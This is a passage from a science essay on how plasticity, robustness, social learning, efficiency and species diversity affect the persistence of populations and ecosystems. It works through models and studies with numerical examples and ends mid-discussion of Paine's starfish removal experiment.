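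*Phenotypic plasticity and population viability* (Reed, Waples and colleagues, 2010) simulated a more realistic version. Each individual had a trait, such as a flowering date, that affected its chance of surviving to breed. The best value of the trait varied at random from one generation to the next. All individuals in a generation received the same cue, which predicted the best value with a reliability between 0 (no relationship) and 1 (perfect correlation). Individuals adjusted their trait to the cue, and the strength of this adjustment ranged across simulations from zero to almost one unit of trait per unit of cue. The study ran 500 populations for 150 generations under each set of conditions.

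When the environment varied moderately and the cue's reliability was above about 0.6, almost no population with any plasticity died out, compared with around 20% of those without it. When reliability was below about 0.5, strongly plastic populations died out considerably more often than weakly plastic ones. Maintaining plasticity carried no fitness penalty in the model, so the extra extinctions came entirely from bad responses.

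The model's set-up explains why the turning point is near 0.5. If the cue and the best trait value both vary with variance V, the average squared gap between the population's typical trait and the best one is

V × (1 − 2rb + b²)

where r is the cue's reliability and b is the strength of the response. With no response, the gap is V. With a full response (b = 1), it is 2V(1 − r), which is smaller than V only if r is above 0.5. For a cue with a reliability of 0.2, a full response increases the squared gap by 60%. But a response of strength 0.2 reduces it by 4%, and in general the best strength equals the reliability of the cue. Responding is therefore not harmful in itself, only responding more strongly than the cue deserves.

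When Reed and colleagues made the environment vary much more, however, nearly all the populations with little or no plasticity died out, no matter how reliable the cue was. Strongly plastic populations had a good chance of surviving, but only if the cue was reliable.

Reed and colleagues also cite a 1992 model by Nancy Moran in which, when there was no useful cue, randomly assigned traits matched individuals to their environment better than plasticity did. In the example above, the population would stay level if each animal tossed its own coin, but would shrink if they all followed a shared cue that was right half the time. The desert annuals whose seeds germinate in different years spread their risk in a similar way.

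### Can a population stop following a bad cue?

Plasticity could not evolve in Reed and colleagues' simulations, but it can in nature. In a 2020 evolution experiment, populations evolved less plasticity when their environment was less predictable (*Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments*). Natural selection can therefore weaken a response that has become unreliable, if the population survives long enough.

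The ability to respond may not make a lineage more fragile. Botero et al. (2015) modelled environments that differed in how predictable they were and how fast they changed. Depending on the environment, the best strategy was plasticity that individuals could reverse, plasticity fixed during development, spreading risk, or adapting genetically. Populations could usually evolve to cope with a large change if the same strategy remained best, but even a small change often led to rapid collapse if it made a different strategy best.

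An individual that can keep adjusting its traits also depends less on predicting future conditions. In Reed and colleagues' model, the cue set each individual's trait once, for life. Most models of evolving plasticity make the same assumption, which *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, a 2025 review, criticises because many real traits keep changing as conditions do. *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity* (2022) notes that predictability depends partly on how fast the organism responds. A plant that takes a month to grow a different kind of leaf needs a cue that predicts next month's weather, but a lizard that can walk into the shade only has to sense the current temperature.

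Small losses of predictability may do no harm. *A multi-year experiment shows that lower precipitation predictability encourages plants' early life stages* (2019) reports an experiment that made rainfall slightly less predictable for two plant species. The effects were mostly positive, but the experiment did not include extreme events.

### Evolutionary traps

A formerly reliable cue can also become systematically misleading when people suddenly alter an environment. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the bad decision is about where to live. For example, newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest horizon, which was the sea for millions of years but is now sometimes a row of lit hotels.

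According to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), animals in the worst traps prefer the most harmful option because it now carries the signs that used to mark the best one. Independent errors don't help much in these traps. If a cue in the example above is right only 20% of the time, a population whose members err independently still shrinks by 30% a generation.

Better senses and greater mobility can make a trap worse. Suppose one of ten nesting sites is a trap that looks better than the others. A bird that settles at random loses its brood one time in ten, while a bird that can inspect all ten sites and picks the most attractive loses its brood every time.

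Schlaepfer and colleagues explain that a trap can cause extinction if the population falls below a critical size before it adapts, so the outcome depends on how fast numbers fall and how fast the animals change their response. A later paper, *Introduced species as evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues, 2005), discusses how native species can escape the traps that invasive species create, through evolution or learning. Learning can be much faster, but an animal has to survive its mistake to learn from it. A bird that loses one brood can nest elsewhere the next year, but a hatchling turtle that crawls onto a road can be killed before it learns to avoid roads.

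### Behaviour that shields the body from selection

Even a response that works well can leave a lineage unprepared for a larger change. In the 1940s, the biologist Charles Bogert noticed that lizards in hot deserts and cool cloud forests had similar body temperatures because they moved between sun and shade. He argued that this behavior would weaken natural selection on their physiology, since lizards that rarely get too hot gain little from tolerating heat.

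Huey, Hertz and Sinervo (2003), in *Behavioral Drive versus Behavioral Inertia in Evolution*, named this the Bogert effect and measured it in *Anolis cristatellus*, a lizard that lives from the coast to the mountains of Puerto Rico. To estimate how warm the lizards would be if they made no effort to control their temperature, the team used readings from randomly chosen perches, which show the temperature a lizard would reach there. Researchers often take such readings with hollow copper models of the animal. The team then compared these hypothetical "null" lizards with real ones caught at the same places and times.

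| | Real lizards | Null lizards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in average body temperature between a lowland site in August and a mountain site in January | 7.3°C | 13.8°C |
| Predicted sprint speed at the lowland site in August, as a share of the maximum | 84.6% | 66.0% |
| Predicted sprint speed at the mountain site in January, as a share of the maximum | 84.4% | 68.9% |

Null lizards, hypothetical lizards that don't regulate their temperature through behavior, would be too hot in the lowlands and too cold in the mountains, so selection should favor different physiologies in the two places. Real lizards run about equally well in both, so selection for different physiologies is much weaker. In laboratory experiments where insects and other small organisms could not escape a fixed temperature, most of the traits studied evolved quickly. Huey and colleagues suspect that these traits would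 have evolved more slowly if the animals had been free to move.

The danger comes when behaviour no longer protects the animal. A lizard can move into the shade on a hot day, but if the shade becomes too hot, it has to rely on its body's heat tolerance, which selection has done little to improve. This is an inference from the lizard study, which did not measure selection directly or examine extinction.

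Huey and colleagues also warn against assuming that behaviour only slows evolution. The mountain lizards keep warm by using logs and open ground instead of shaded tree trunks, and this may create new selection on their legs or colouring. Sol, Stirling and Lefebvre (2005), in *Behavioral Drive or Behavioral Inhibition in Evolution*, found that northern songbirds with relatively large brains had generally split into more subspecies. We would expect this if new behaviour exposes animals to new kinds of selection more often than it shields them from old ones.

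### How flexibility buys time

A lineage benefits from harsher selection only if it survives that selection. Suppose a sudden change leaves a population of 10,000 badly adapted, it needs ten generations to evolve a solution, and it will die out if it falls below 100. Without any plasticity, it shrinks by 40% a generation and would have about 60 members after ten generations, too few to survive. If some plasticity slows the decline to 20% a generation, about 1,070 members remain and the population survives.

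Plasticity may also slow evolution by weakening selection. But even if adaptation took twice as long, about 115 animals would remain after twenty generations. The population would end up smaller with plasticity than without it only if plasticity made adaptation take more than about 2.3 times as long. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. X. Variation versus uncertainty* (2012) describes the same process in earlier models of abrupt change, in which plasticity slows the initial decline and the larger remaining population is more likely to adapt before it disappears. Biologists call this kind of recovery evolutionary rescue.

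Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, examined change that continues steadily, such as a warming climate. In their model, the trait value that suits the environment keeps moving and the population evolves after it, always some distance behind. If the distance becomes too large, deaths exceed births and the population dies out. The fastest change it can survive is

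critical rate = √(2rγ / T) × G / |B − b|

Here r is the population's maximum growth rate, γ is the strength of selection towards the best trait value, T is the generation time and G is the heritable variation in the trait. For each unit of environmental change, B is how far the best value moves and b is how far plasticity moves the trait.

Suppose the best date for a bird to lay its eggs moves four days earlier for each degree of warming. If birds can lay three days earlier per degree without genetic change, evolution only has to supply the remaining day. The population can then survive warming four times as fast as one without such plasticity. Chevin and colleagues found that plasticity weakens selection and slows genetic change, but that the direct benefit of a better-matched trait more than makes up for this.

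Too strong a response can do harm, since the formula depends on the size of the gap in either direction. Birds that laid nine days earlier per degree would overshoot by five days and do worse than birds that did not respond. Plasticity may also reduce the maximum growth rate, and if the reduction is large enough, an intermediate amount of plasticity is best. In the egg-laying example, though, plasticity would have to cut the growth rate to a sixteenth of its former value to cancel the benefit.

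The model assumes that plasticity works the same way however far the environment changes. Chevin and colleagues acknowledge that many responses probably reach a physiological limit, and that little is known about how plasticity works in conditions a species has rarely met. Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, found that environmental change that speeds up or slows down is more dangerous than steady change at the same average rate, unless plasticity is strong enough or useful genetic variation is plentiful.

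A limited response can therefore help or harm a lineage. If lizards can offset the first three degrees of warming by using shade, their population will still be large at that point, but their bodies will have changed little. A lineage without this behaviour would be better adapted to heat by then, if it had survived. Using shade is a disadvantage only if warming is slow enough for the lineage without it to adapt, and then goes beyond what shade can offset.

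### Protection that lets the parts decay

Selection can also stop maintaining abilities that a lineage already has. *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* (Frank, 2007) gives the example of glasses. Because glasses let people with poor eyesight see well, natural eyesight may get worse over many generations, even if people wearing glasses see better than their ancestors did.

Frank's mathematical example is a receptor, a molecule on a cell that has to respond to the right chemical signal and ignore similar wrong ones. A cell can improve its accuracy in two ways. It can build a more discriminating receptor, which releases wrong molecules faster. It can also add a delay before the receptor sends its signal, so that most wrong molecules have fallen off by then. The ratio of correct to false signals, for equal numbers of right and wrong molecules binding, is

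e^(δτ)

where δ is the receptor's power to discriminate and τ is the length of the delay. With δ = 3 and τ = 2, the ratio is e⁶, or about 400 to 1. If the delay increases to 3, a receptor with δ = 2 is just as accurate. The longer delay loses some correct signals too, but if discriminating receptors are expensive to make, a cell with a delay and a cheaper receptor may do better overall.

Frank calls this the paradox of robustness. Protecting the whole organism makes the quality of each part matter less, so selection favors parts that need fewer resources but work less well. Harmful mutations can also build up in a protected part, but Frank expects this effect to be weaker. Once the parts have decayed, the organism depends on the protection and can't easily lose it. Further protections may then evolve on top, and the parts beneath them may decay in turn.

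The organism is better off as long as the protection works. But it becomes fragile to anything that disables that protection, and an ancestor with better parts might have survived the same failure. Frank considers the logic certain but leaves open how important the process has been in the history of life, and suggests testing it by evolving microbes in the laboratory.

Shreesha and Levin (2023), in *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model*, simulated something similar. Each virtual embryo was a row of cells, each with an inherited number. The closer the numbers were to ascending order, the fitter the embryo. Some embryos had to keep the order they inherited. In others, neighbouring cells could swap places before selection, up to a limit the researchers called the embryo's competency. Offspring inherited the original order, not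 the sorted one.

Embryos that could not rearrange their cells took well over 200 generations to reach perfect order. The most competent embryos, which could make up to 400 swaps, took fewer than six. But their inherited order stopped improving early on, because embryos with good genes no longer had an advantage over those that had rearranged their cells.

When competency could evolve too, it rose from between 1 and 15 swaps to about 470. Within about 20 generations, the quality of an embryo's inherited order no longer predicted its fitness. The inherited order eventually settled at a score of 52%, close to the 50% expected from random order, so almost all the order in the finished embryo came from sorting. If something had suddenly stopped the cells from moving, the embryos would have been little better than random, although Shreesha and Levin did not simulate this.

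The result reversed when each unit of competency carried a small penalty. Embryos still reached perfect order quickly by sorting, but their inherited order then kept improving and their competency fell. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect: individuals first solve a problem by being flexible, which gives selection time to build the solution into their genes.

Which outcome occurs depends largely on the relative fitness penalties of the alternatives. Good parts carry a high penalty in Frank's model, so protection replaces them. In Shreesha and Levin's model, a good inherited order carries no penalty, so it replaces sorting as soon as sorting has one. They note that nobody knows how large the penalty for cellular competency is in any living animal, and they describe their simulation as a toy model.

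Planarians, a group of flatworms, have been suggested as a possible natural example of protection without much selection pressure on the genes. Some planarians reproduce by splitting in two, and they accumulate mutations until different cells have different numbers of chromosomes. Yet a fragment of the worm can regrow into a complete, normal body. *Darwin's agential materials* (Levin, 2023) describes a ratchet in which evolution keeps improving the problem-solving ability of cells because improving anatomy directly through genes is difficult. But splitting would pass on mutations with or without this ability, so the accumulated mutations don't show that problem-solving ability caused the genome to decay. Planarians are also extremely hardy, which makes them an odd example of fragility.

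Organisms can also be robust without depending on a single protection. *Degeneracy* (2010) argues that robustness and the capacity to evolve can coexist when different parts can do the same job in some circumstances but also have other uses. If one part fails, another can take over, and selection can act on the differences between them.

### Fast copiers and sturdy copiers

Damage to genes can reverse which of two lineages wins. Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) using Avida, a software world in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They evolved 40 pairs of populations from 40 different ancestors. Conditions within each pair were identical, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other.

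In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. Wilke and colleagues then made the two types in each of these pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster type won at low rates, but the slower type won in every pair once the rate was high enough, a result the researchers called "survival of the flattest". Caltech, where some of the researchers worked, described the fast type as living on a high, narrow peak, where most mutations lead sharply down, and the slow type as living on a lower, broader peak, where a mutation usually makes little difference.

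A calculation with invented numbers reproduces the effect. Suppose a fast program makes three copies of itself in the time a slow one makes two, but 90% of mutations ruin the fast program and only 30% ruin the slow one. With an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 2.74 working copies and the slow one 1.94. With an average of one mutation per copy, the fast program leaves 1.22 and the slow one 1.48. They leave the same number of working copies at an average of about 0.68 mutations per copy.

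Later work found the same reversal in living things. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007) compared two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock. The faster-growing population won under normal conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* (2013) found that the mutation rate at which robust types take over is much lower in small populations. A disaster that kills most of a population could therefore shift the advantage to the more robust type even if the mutation rate stays the same.

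Robust populations do not always win when mutations are common. In simulations of self-copying molecules, *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* (2014) matched robust populations against less robust ones that replicated at similar overall rates. The less robust populations won every contest except one, in which the mutation rate was close to the highest they could tolerate.

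These experiments show a drawback of high performance, but they measured performance as copying speed, which is not agency. They are relevant to agency only if capable organisms are also easier to ruin, for example because responding well requires eyes, nerves and muscles that all work together. That is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The slow types had also already evolved under the disturbance, a lasting rise in the mutation rate. A lineage that faces such damage for the first time may not have had a chance to become robust.

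### When everyone copies everyone else

Learning from others is usually safer and takes less effort than trial and error, but it depends on some individuals learning directly from their environment. Hal Whitehead of Dalhousie University and Peter Richerson of the University of California, Davis, modelled what happens when too few individuals learn this way. Jones (2009), in *Conformists may kill civilizations*, reports that they suggested copying the majority may have contributed to the collapse of some past human populations.

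In their simulations, individuals could work out for themselves how to behave, at some loss of fitness, or could copy others. When the environment changed often, copied behaviour soon became outdated, and individual learners stayed in the population. Populations were in danger when the environment stayed stable for long periods and then changed greatly. During a stable period, copiers got the right behaviour without losing fitness to learning, and selection could eliminate individual learning altogether. When the environment then changed, nobody was left to work out the new behaviour for others to copy, and the population could shrink or die out.

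A simplified example shows how quickly learners can disappear. Suppose copiers multiply by 1.1 in each quiet generation and individual learners by 1.0, while food limits the whole population to 1,000. If half the population starts as learners, only about eight learners are left after 50 generations. After 100 generations, the expected number is below one. The population stays at 1,000 throughout, so a headcount would not reveal the loss of learners.

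Copying can also turn independent errors into shared ones. If a thousand animals each judge for themselves where to feed, some will probably find the right place after a change. But animals that all follow the majority can all be wrong together, so they face the same losses as a population that follows a single cue.

Whitehead and Richerson found that individual learning was less likely to disappear when it put learners at little disadvantage, when the population was large, and when the young copied their parents or did not simply conform to the majority. Even after copying had completely replaced individual learning, populations could usually survive if individuals preferred to copy those who were doing well. This preference can spread a useful new habit that only a few animals have, whereas conformity would suppress it. Whitehead thinks any population needs a mixture of individual learning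 and copying (Dalhousie University, *Conformity kills*, 2010).

The mixture may not need many independent learners. Kandler and Laland (2013) cite an earlier finding by Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd that, if the environment does not change too quickly, individuals can keep their behaviour well adapted by copying faithfully most of the time and relying on their own evidence when it is compelling. *Model 19*, part of a tutorial on models of cultural evolution, describes "critical learners", who copy first and work things out for themselves only if the copied behaviour turns out to be wrong. They outcompete both those who only copy and those who never copy.

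Critical learners need to find out that a habit has stopped working before it is too late to replace it. An animal that copies a feeding method learns within hours whether it produces food, but one that copies an escape route may not discover that the route is blocked until a predator is chasing it.

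## Are ecosystems with powerful or efficient dominant members easier to disrupt?

An animal depends on the ecosystem around it, however well it responds to change. A fish that can outswim everything in its lake will still starve if its prey disappear. In many ecosystems, a few dominant species largely determine how much food and shelter the others get.

Efficient dominant species seem to make an ecosystem easier to disrupt when they crowd out species that would cope better with some disturbances. Powerful species have no such consistent effect. Some powerful grazers and predators keep their ecosystems varied, but losing them may change those ecosystems drastically.

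### Quick recovery and room to recover

Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, distinguished stability from resilience. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system that returns faster and fluctuates less is more stable. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same relationships between populations. Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, renamed them "engineering resilience" and "ecological resilience". The measure of ecological resilience is the size of disturbance a system can absorb before its structure changes.

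A ball in a valley illustrates the difference. In a narrow, steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after a nudge, but a harder push sends it over the rim into the next valley. In a wide, gentle valley, the ball rolls back slowly but stays inside even after a hard push. A simple equation treats the two properties separately:

rate of change of x = −kx(1 − x²/w²)

Here x is the ball's distance from the bottom, k is how fast it returns after a small push, and w is the distance to the rim. Suppose one lake has k = 2 and w = 1, and another has k = 0.5 and w = 4. After a very small disturbance, the first lake recovers four times as fast. After a disturbance of size 2, only the second lake recovers. Someone who had seen only small disturbances would probably think the first lake was tougher.

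The rim is a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system keeps changing towards a different state even if the push stops. A large disturbance can carry a system past its tipping point. The valley can also shrink until a disturbance that the system used to absorb carries it over the rim.

Holling thinks this happened to the lake trout, a top predator in Lake Michigan. Fishers caught around six million pounds of trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years before the population collapsed, and by the 1950s it was nearly extinct. The trigger may have been the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that spread through the Great Lakes after a canal was built. Lampreys were still scarce at the time, but fishing had left the trout population less able to absorb extra deaths, which was not apparent from the steady catches.

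Several things changed in the lake at once, so the trout alone are weak evidence for a tipping point. Lake Erie's herring are better evidence because they declined in the early 1920s, before the water deteriorated most, and did not recover when fishing eased. Holling acknowledged that the examples were a biased sample and that some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered fully.

### When efficient species take over

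African grasslands show how efficient species can reduce resilience. Holling describes two groups of grasses in the dry parts of eastern and southern Africa. One group turns sunlight into leaves efficiently but keeps most of its mass above ground and suffers in droughts. The other grows less efficiently but has deep roots that help it survive drought and grazing.

Wild herds used to graze some grasslands intensely and then move on. Efficient grasses had the advantage between visits and deep-rooted grasses had it during them, so both persisted. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle that grazed moderately all the time. This gave the efficient grasses a constant advantage, and the land became more productive. But with fewer deep-rooted grasses to hold soil and water, a drought could turn the grassland into scrub.

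An ecosystem can also fluctuate wildly and still persist. The spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifers in eastern Canada, is extremely rare in most years. Between the early 1700s and Holling's 1973 paper, six outbreaks killed most of the mature balsam firs. Fir outcompetes spruce and birch between outbreaks. The outbreaks reverse this advantage and let young trees replace old ones, and the young trees later feed new generations of budworm. Holling considered the forest highly unstable and thought this instability made it highly resilient.

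In the 1950s and 1960s, people sprayed insecticide to suppress the outbreaks. The spraying protected the paper industry for a while, but left large areas of similar, partly damaged trees that were vulnerable to a worse outbreak. (Holling later added that such crises can also prompt better management, as one did in New Brunswick.)

Efficient predators can also destabilize an ecosystem. In an early model by Nicholson and Bailey, predators search at random and their numbers depend on how much prey the previous generation found. Predators are therefore too numerous when prey are declining and too few when prey are increasing. The swings in both populations grow until one species dies out.

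Holling found that uneven attacks can prevent this. Suppose parasites make an average of two attacks per caterpillar, and one attack is fatal. If the attacks fall at random, about 14% of the caterpillars escape. If the same number of attacks falls only on the more exposed half, about 51% escape. The parasites waste many attacks on caterpillars that have already been attacked, but enough caterpillars survive to feed the next generation of parasites.

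### Does efficiency lead to collapse?

Lance Gunderson and Holling combined ideas like these into a general model, the adaptive cycle, which has four phases:

- **Growth:** species quickly colonize open ground and use the available resources.
- **Conservation:** growth slows as the system stores up resources and its parts become more tightly connected.
- **Release:** a disturbance such as fire, drought or an insect outbreak breaks up the structure and frees the resources.
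- **Reorganization:** survivors and newcomers form a new system, which may differ from the old one.

The model's main idea is that resilience shrinks during the first two phases. As a forest matures, for example, its trees store more wood and grow closer together, so a fire has more fuel and can spread further. The model also includes smaller, faster cycles within larger, slower ones, an arrangement Gunderson and Holling call panarchy. A fire usually stays small, but it can spread through a whole forest if most of the forest is late in the conservation phase.

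Even the model's supporters acknowledge that it is hard to test. Allen, Angeler and colleagues (2014), in *Panarchy theory and application*, attribute this to the complexity of the processes. Sundstrom and Allen, in *The adaptive cycle*, concede that there is little evidence of adaptive cycles in real data, but argue that the cycle is more than a metaphor, citing similar patterns of growth and collapse in simulated ecosystems, companies and ancient states. They also say that systems need not go through the phases in a fixed order. This makes the model more realistic but harder to refute, since almost any history of growth and decline could fit it.

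*Actor-Network Theory* (2022) describes an exception in which trees eventually overcome a bog's resistance to invasion and turn it into forest. The ecosystem reorganizes without a release phase in which it loses nutrients.

Attempts to measure the cycle have had mixed results. *Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle* (Angeler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) found support for some of the cycle's premises in the spring and summer blooms of Baltic Sea plankton from 1994 to 2011. But changes in light and temperature help drive these blooms, so they are not a strong test of whether a system's own efficiency makes it fragile. *Computing the adaptive cycle* (zu Castell and Schrenk, 2020) developed a general method for estimating a system's position in the cycle from data. *Measuring system resilience through a comparison of information- and flow-based network analyses* (2024) used one kind of network analysis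 to find the cycle's phases on an island, but did not find them in data on the flow of materials through the same island.

Ammar, Puntila-Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, applied the cycle to a computer model of the food web in the Finnish Archipelago Sea, with 28 groups of organisms and 16 scenarios for the years to 2090. They used three measures of how energy and material flow through the web:

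| Part of the adaptive cycle | Measure | What it reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connectedness | Ascendency | How much flows through the web, and how organized the flows are |
| Potential | Capacity | The highest value that ascendency could reach |
| Resilience | Overhead | The spare or alternative pathways |

In the formulas, capacity equals ascendency plus overhead, so if a food web's capacity stays the same, any rise in connectedness must lower its resilience score. A trade-off between these scores is therefore not evidence that efficiency causes collapse, though spare pathways may well help a real ecosystem survive. Ammar and colleagues also identified the phases partly by matching their results to Gunderson and Holling's description, so the study applies the cycle more than it tests it.

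The adaptive cycle is a useful way to look for hidden fragility, and it describes some forests and grasslands well, but the evidence does not show that every efficient ecosystem follows it.

### A forest designed to resist fire

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle make a more precise argument that efficiency creates fragility. They propose that design or natural selection can make a system robust to the disturbances it was shaped to withstand but extremely sensitive to others.

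Their example is an imaginary forest on a square grid. Each cell holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one cell, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards:

yield = share of cells planted − average share burned

If trees are planted at random, the yield is highest when around 59% of the cells hold trees. Beyond that, most trees belong to one connected cluster, and a single spark can burn nearly all of them. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can get a much higher yield by leaving lines of empty cells as firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle achieved yields above 0.9 on a 32-by-32 grid by adding one tree at a time wherever it raised the expected yield most.

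Firebreaks take up space, so the best plan puts more of them where sparks are common. *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) shows that, on a flat surface, the ideal size of each patch of trees is proportional to the frequency of sparks raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are eight times as common, patches should be a quarter of the size.

Suppose an 800-hectare forest has a dry half, where eight out of nine sparks land, and a wet half. The planner divides the dry half into 40 patches of 10 hectares and the wet half into 10 patches of 40 hectares. The same total length of firebreak could instead divide the whole forest into 45 equal patches of about 17.8 hectares. The table shows the average area that one spark burns:

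| | Sparks land as expected | The pattern reverses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patches matched to the expected sparks | 13.3 hectares | 36.7 hectares |
| Equal patches | 17.8 hectares | 17.8 hectares |

The matched design does 25% better than equal patches if the planner predicts the pattern of sparks correctly, but loses about twice as much if the pattern reverses. A construction mistake can also make fires larger. If a single tree grows in a firebreak between two of the large patches, a fire can burn 80 hectares instead of 40. The forest is fragile because the planner has used the available protection elsewhere. Nothing in it has decayed, so this differs from Frank's paradox of robustness, in which protection lets the protected parts decay.

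The result assumes that the planner knows the usual pattern of sparks, tries only to maximize the average yield, and controls the whole forest. Newman and colleagues changed the second assumption by giving large losses extra weight. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion, while very large fires became much rarer. They also expect such a forest to cope better with design mistakes and changed spark patterns, because its largest patches are smaller. A designer can therefore avoid much of the fragility for a small loss of yield, at least in this model.

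Carlson and Doyle stress that their model is not meant to represent any real forest. Newman and colleagues found that it gives the wrong distribution of fire sizes. When a given size increases tenfold, fires above that size become about 32 times rarer in the model, but only about three times rarer in real forests.

The biggest problem with applying the model to ecosystems is that it assumes a single planner. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) points out that most complex systems have many decision-makers, each responsible for a small part, and models them as self-interested players. Trees don't leave gaps to protect the forest from fire, because natural selection favors trees that have more offspring, even if they make the whole forest more likely to burn.

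The model fits a single organism better, because selection acts on how well its parts work together. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (2006) applies the model to the ageing immune system. Over a lifetime, cells specialized for past infections replace cells that could respond to new ones. In the model, the body becomes more robust to common infections and more fragile to rare ones, even without wear and tear.

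Competition can have a similar effect without a planner. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) argues that firms keep cutting inventories because stock ties up money, which pushes the whole economy towards a point where a small disruption can spread widely. This fragile state can disappear when there are enough alternative suppliers, so an efficient system need not be fragile if it has other ways to do the same job.

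### Why differences between species matter

In 2003, Thomas Elmqvist and colleagues described response diversity as the range of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function. For example, two grasses that both feed grazing animals provide response diversity if one tolerates drought and the other tolerates cold, but not if both die in a drought, at least for droughts.

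The insurance hypothesis holds that ecosystems with more species function more steadily because some species can compensate when others decline. How well this works depends on how similarly the species respond. Suppose n equally common species each fluctuate by c relative to their average, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. Their combined total fluctuates by

c × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

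If each species fluctuates by 40%, the total fluctuates as follows:

| Number of species | Independent (ρ = 0) | Partly similar (ρ = 0.5) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| 16 | 10% | 29% | 40% |

Four species that respond independently provide more insurance than sixteen that respond in partly similar ways. Variety protected the groups of marine animals in Knope's study in the same way.

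A dominant species can remove most of this insurance. If ten equally common species fluctuate independently, their total fluctuates by about 13%. If one of them makes up 91% of the total and the others 1% each, the total fluctuates by 36%, almost as much as a single species. But if the dominant species fluctuates by only 10%, the total fluctuates by about 9%, less than with ten equal species. Dominance is therefore mainly dangerous when a disturbance hits the dominant species hard.

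David Tilman and John Downing (1994) tested the insurance hypothesis using a severe drought that struck Minnesota in 1987 and 1988. They were already monitoring 207 grassland plots with different numbers of species. The plots with the most species lost about half of their plant mass, while those with the fewest lost more than 80%. However, many plots had few species because the researchers had added nitrogen fertilizer, which also changed the kinds of plants that grew there. Tilman and Downing corrected for this statistically, but the correction may not have removed the whole effect.

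*Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* (2026) supports the insurance hypothesis with qualifications. It found that grasslands with more response diversity functioned more steadily, but their mix of species changed more. This would make sense if species that tolerate a disturbance replace those that do not. An ecosystem can therefore be robust even when many of its species are not, and an individual species may gain little from the diversity around it.

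*Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* (2025) examined short, sudden disturbances and found that the benefit of having species that respond differently depends on how those species affect one another. For example, a drought-tolerant plant might normally make up for the loss of a competitor, but if it needs that competitor's shade, both could decline.

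### How one extinction leads to others

A secondary extinction happens when the loss of one species causes another to die out. In the simplest simulations of a food web, researchers remove species one at a time and then remove any animal that has no food left. They often measure robustness as the share of species they have to remove directly before half of all species are gone. If removing 30 species from a web of 100 causes another 20 to disappear, the web's robustness is 0.3. The highest possible value is 0.5, which means no secondary extinctions occurred.

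Jennifer Dunne and Richard Williams (2009) used this method on several kinds of model food web. In most cases, the more realistic webs were more robust if they had more species and a larger share of the possible feeding links. This is evidence against a simple version of the adaptive cycle in which more connection always makes a system more fragile. A feeding link can give a species an alternative food source, unlike a connection between burning trees, which only spreads the damage. Dunne and Williams also found that feeding hierarchies, in which animals mostly eat species below them, made the webs less robust.

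These simulations probably underestimate secondary extinctions, because an animal can starve long before it loses its last kind of prey. *Effects of macroalgae loss in an Antarctic marine food web* (2018) tested stricter rules by removing up to 20 kinds of seaweed from a model of Potter Cove, Antarctica. Under these rules, a predator that loses four of its ten prey species survives if it needs at least 50% of them, but dies out if it needs 75%. Large numbers of secondary extinctions occurred only when animals needed more than half of their prey species, and the food web collapsed only at a threshold of 75%, which is unrealistic according to the paper.

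Top predators depend on every level below them and are usually few in number, which might make them especially likely to disappear in such cascades. Suppose a lake holds 100,000 minnows and 100 pike, and a loss of plankton reduces both by 95%. The 5,000 remaining minnows can probably recover, but the five remaining pike may not. But a top predator that eats many species can lose several of them and still have food.

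In Peter Roopnarine's simulations of fossil communities, moderate reductions in the food produced by plants or plankton caused few secondary extinctions, but the number rose sharply once the reductions passed a threshold. Payne and colleagues report that models of this kind predict greater losses among smaller-bodied species, which tend to be lower in the food web. We would expect the opposite if top consumers were always the most vulnerable.

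The fossil evidence is also inconsistent. The end-Cretaceous extinction has the strongest evidence for a collapse of plant and plankton growth, and in some groups large species were more likely to die out. *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event* (2024) reconstructed a food web from the Toarcian crisis, one of the smaller extinctions that Clapham studied. It compared 13 extinction scenarios, one random and twelve that removed animals in ascending or descending order of one of six traits. In the scenario that best matched the fossils, animals living in the sediment died out first, and the losses then spread to consumers higher in the web. Top consumers can therefore suffer heavily even if a disturbance does not affect them directly, but there is no good evidence that they always suffer most.

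### Powerful species that steady an ecosystem

Removing a powerful consumer can harm an ecosystem, so such consumers don't always make ecosystems fragile. In 1963, Robert Paine began removing a species of predatory starfish from part of a rocky shore in Washington State. The starfish had been eating mussels and barnacles, which otherwise crowd out other species. Without the starfish, the number of species in the community he studied fell from 15 to 8.

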